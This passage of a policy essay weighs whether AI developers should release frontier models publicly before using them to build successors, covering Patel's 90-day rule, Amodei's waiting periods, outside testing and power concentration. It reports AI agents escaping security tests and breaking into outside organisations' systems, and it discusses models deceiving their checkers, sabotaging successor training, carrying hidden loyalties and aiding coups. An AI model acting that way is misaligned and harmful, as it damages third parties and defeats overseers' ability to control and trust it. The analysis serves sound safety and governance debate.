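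An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back, even if doing so hurt the company.

Two dozen anonymous sources don't show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed in its published reply that its internal models were hard to control. Anthropic's reply also counts against the third proposal, since a model that deceives the people checking it will be deceiving Anthropic's own staff.

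### Harm without a customer

In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that an AI agent had escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model it used only internally. The company first treated the incident as a security failure, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

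OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. One case involved an internal research model, and the others Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, left them connected. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data.

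The search missed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across it in August while gathering records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

None of these incidents required an outside customer. But they all happened during tests of hacking ability, so they are weaker evidence about everyday internal use. Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards of its released models and had been told that they were in a simulation. A developer would also want to run such tests before releasing a model, so a promise to release it would not have prevented the incidents.

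How the cases came to light matters more for the choice between release and secrecy. Two of the first three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so they could not have complained or sued. Anthropic started looking because a competitor had admitted to an incident of its own, and it found the fourth case because an outside evaluator was going to see the records. A developer working in complete secrecy would have had neither prompt to look.

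### Patel's argument for releasing first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to stop developers from using secret models to build their successors. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous job that anyone can give a model, because the model could corrupt the ones that come after it.
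2. The problems a developer has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before letting the model build its successor.
3. A model that is too unreliable for the public is therefore too unreliable to build its successor.
4. No developer should use a model for that job until the public has had it for at least 90 days.

The rule would apply to the whole industry. A developer could withhold a model indefinitely, or until its filters were ready, provided it did not use the model to develop the model's successor.

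The third step is not enough to support the fourth, because a developer could make a model reliable enough to release and then not release it. Patel therefore also has to show that release itself does some good. He expects it to help developers correct misalignment, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, prevent a dangerous concentration of power and reduce racing. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier, without the 90 days, and argues in *If it's not safe for the public* that secrecy intensifies the race unnecessarily.

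Patel supports the second premise with an example. If a developer's monitoring can't catch a model helping a user make a biological weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training data. Missing the tampering would be worse, because the next model can do everything the current one can and more.

### Are the problems of release really a subset?

The public includes people who want to do harm. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to make a weapon. If each has a 2% chance of tricking the model into giving real help, the developer should expect two of them to succeed. If the same model served only 1,000 employees, probably none of them would want to make a weapon, even before any vetting.

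Before release, a developer therefore has to work out how to resist a large number of determined attackers, a problem that hardly arises when the model stays inside. Conversely, internal use raises a problem that hardly arises with release, which is catching a model that sabotages its successor. A filter for questions about viruses checks for a known subject, but sabotage might take only a few lines of code that look like everyone else's. A developer could be good at catching dangerous questions and bad at catching sabotage, or the reverse.

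| | Hostile users can't trick the model | Hostile users can trick the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model does research honestly | Safe to release and to build its successor | Unsafe to release, but perhaps safe with vetted staff |
| Model sabotages research when it can | Might pass 90 days in public, but unsafe to build its successor | Unsafe for either |

The top right-hand cell is a counterexample to Patel's second premise, so the two sets of problems overlap, but neither contains the other. The exception is limited, though, because a model that is easy to trick is also a hazard inside the company, if a smaller one. Staff accounts can be stolen, as the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview showed, and an agent doing research may read a web page where a stranger has planted instructions.

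How much of the argument holds depends on why the developer is withholding the model. A developer that fears criminals would misuse the model can let trusted staff keep using it without contradicting itself. But if it fears that the model deceives the people checking it, it has even more reason to worry when the model is writing its successor's training code. Mills's sources described both fears, but the second was prominent, and on that one Patel seems to be right.

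The bottom left-hand cell is a problem for the 90-day rule. AdamYedidia, who found most of the essay persuasive, doubted that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model was safe to use for building its successors. Patel makes this objection harder to answer by conceding that the public version might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use it to speed up their own. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable, the filtered version, had been available to the public. Nobody outside the company would then have seen the model do AI research, which is the work the rule covers.

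A public trial of Fable would still reveal something about Mythos, because the two share weights. If Fable lied to accountants about whether it had finished a task, Anthropic would have good reason to suspect that Mythos lied to engineers. The trial would be less likely to expose a model that behaved well in ordinary work and badly only when it had a chance to influence its successor.

### Why the gap may grow

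Patel expects developers to hold back more of what they have unless something forces them to release it. A release takes work that doesn't help internal research, such as building filters, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies, dealing with lawyers and training the model to design slides. If new models begin to replace office workers, each release could also bring a public or political backlash, which a company could avoid by using the models quietly. The revenue from today's models may also look small compared with what a company could gain by reaching much stronger ones first.

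Developers also have a commercial motive to save their best models for their own products. Big Technology argues that the strength of this motive depends on the size of the developer's lead. A developer with a long lead does best by selling access at a high price, while one with only a narrow lead might do better to keep the model to itself. Keeping it would mean losing API revenue, and Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, now has public shareholders who would notice the loss.

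Brinton tried to measure the present gap from a chart in METR's report on Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to most Anthropic employees was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on a scale of capability, or 5.4 points counting the period when Fable 5 was withdrawn. It is hard to say what a few points on such a scale mean in practice. But outsiders could calculate the gap only because METR had published the data, and a developer with no outside evaluator could keep the size of the gap secret.

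### What release adds and what withholding avoids

Releasing a model exposes it to people who look for different things, as Amazon's discovery of the weakness in Fable 5 showed. Ordinary users also help reveal rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, staff who hold 100,000 conversations with it have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while the public would encounter it about 100 times in 100 million conversations.

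Somebody still has to recognise the fault and report it. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had started flattering them, because the flattery was visible in its replies. They would be much less likely to notice a subtle error that favoured the model's own aims, and most would have no reason to look for one.

Releases also show the public what AI can do. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. The public learned of that ability because the company wanted to announce it. A company might be less eager to announce that its model could replace most of its own researchers, and governments would then be making policy for weaker models than the ones in use.

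A developer that kept its best model to itself would face less pressure from customers to make it safe, because they would have little to judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which developers copy one another's safety practices because recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, care about them. Amodei has reason to favor this strategy, since it is his own company's. Recruits could still put some pressure on a developer that withheld its best model.

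Withholding a model keeps it from the few hostile users and denies competitors the outputs they would need to distill it. The second benefit makes Patel's claim about racing uncertain. If a model is public, competitors know what its developer has and may stop racing against something worse that they had imagined. But slower developers could also copy the model, which could help them catch up and push the leader to go faster.

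Withholding a model also keeps it from defenders, unless the developer gives it to a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These partners would catch some of the faults the public would catch, but the developer would choose them, and they might not want to antagonise it.

### Waiting without releasing

Patel's rule amends one that Amodei proposed two days earlier. Under Amodei's version, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The developer would not have to release the model in the meantime.

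Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after the company trains each model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but they can use it for other work (the commitment is quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that even this wait prevents the tightest version of the loop and gives human researchers time to study a model before it contributes to the next one.

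The rule would delay AI progress by less than the length of the wait, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.5. In a 60-day wait, the developer does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150. With the new model, it then makes up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days, so the wait delays its research by 12 days. If the new model would have multiplied the speed by 4, the delay would be 30 days, so the rule has the most effect when a new model is a big advance.

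More detailed estimates are also modest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how quickly AI might advance.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
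| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the forecasts are very uncertain. Still, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates his own proposal would provide only a few months.

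Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add only 84 days, even if nobody did useful research during them. Lifland is more favorable, calling the wait "non-negligible" and good practice for a longer one, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China.

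The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, freeing staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security may be the main benefit of the delay, since a developer that keeps its strongest model inside relies entirely on its own security to protect it. Lifland's group estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but that estimate doesn't measure the security benefit.

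Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have suggested limiting how much smarter than people AI can become, and raising the limit as safety methods improve. Reece says Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are mainly concerned with how far it surpasses people. Altman and Brockman's limit would also cover secret models, if someone could measure them. Patel's amendment would give the public some view of the model, which neither a wait nor a limit does.

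### Power from exclusive use

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raised Patel's worry about concentrated power earlier, arguing that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the group needs far fewer willing people. If only that group has the strongest AI, nobody else has equal means of stopping it. The group might be led by a head of state or a general, or it might be a few executives at an AI company.

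Exclusive use is this dangerous only if AI can replace most of the people whose cooperation matters and the model obeys the group. The group also has to keep its plans secret and have a large enough lead to act before anyone catches up.

The leading developer may not stay ahead for long. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about four weeks of its announcement, which is little time to take over a country. But a lead of the same length matters more as research speeds up. With AI's help at today's level, four weeks of research achieves about as much as eight weeks without it. If AI made research ten times as fast as it would be without AI, a four-week lead would be equivalent to 40 weeks of unaided work.

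Secrecy also looks difficult when more than two dozen people will talk to one reporter, though it would get easier if AI agents took over the work and fewer employees needed to know about it. A model in a data centre can't physically occupy a parliament, and the Pentagon showed this year how much pressure a government can put on an AI company. But the government itself may be the danger. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warned of a surprise seizure of power and gave the example of an automated drone army that would carry out unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

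A model that refuses to help with a coup protects everyone, but a developer that can retrain it in secret can remove the refusal and might also train in a hidden loyalty to one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat hidden loyalties as a separate danger from exclusive access. Wider release would not necessarily reveal them.

Altman has rejected the idea of withholding the best models. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing," he said in a July interview quoted by Big Technology. But a general release of the kind Patel describes would give the public only the filtered version, while the developer kept sole use of the unfiltered one. That would narrow the developer's lead in ordinary abilities, such as writing software, but not in the abilities most useful for seizing power. Publishing the unfiltered model too would remove that lead, but it would also give those abilities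 to everyone else who wanted to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest a middle option in which several independent parties share access to the strongest capabilities and can check on one another.

### Outside testing as a partial substitute

In his June essay, Amodei proposed that a government agency, or private organisations authorised by the government, should test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He based the proposal on aircraft regulation. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against favouritism.

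In June, Amodei mostly described blocking or reversing a model's release, which would matter little to a company that had no plans to release it. A rule that applied only at release would even encourage secrecy. His November essay addresses much of this problem. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei says the government should also be able to block the training and internal use of a frontier model. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began either one, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Lifland supports all of this but expects bitter disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk.

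Evaluators with that kind of access could watch the model do research, which Patel's public trial would miss. They could read its logs, ask why a test had failed, and compare what the company told the government with what its engineers believed, all without giving criminals access to the model. This seems better than 90 days of public use for guarding against a model sabotaging its successor.

A few dozen evaluators are a poor substitute for public use because they will not hold 100 million conversations, so they will miss rare faults that the public would find. The public learns what a secret model can do only if the evaluators may publish their results, and the White House has already decided to keep its own framework for vetting models private. Testing also carries risks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident during its testing of Mythos 5, and all four of Anthropic's incidents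 happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

Evaluators don't give anyone else a share of the model's power either. They can raise the alarm if a company's leaders start to misuse it, but this only helps if the leaders can't dismiss them and someone in government is willing to act. If the government is misusing the model, the evaluators would need a court, a legislature or the press to listen.

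Amodei wants the new rules to leave existing liability law intact, so a company that complied with them could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough because companies' incentives differ from the public's. Liability is especially weak for internal models, whose victims may never learn that a model was involved. Amodei's proposed duty to disclose serious incidents publicly would help, at least for incidents the developer finds.
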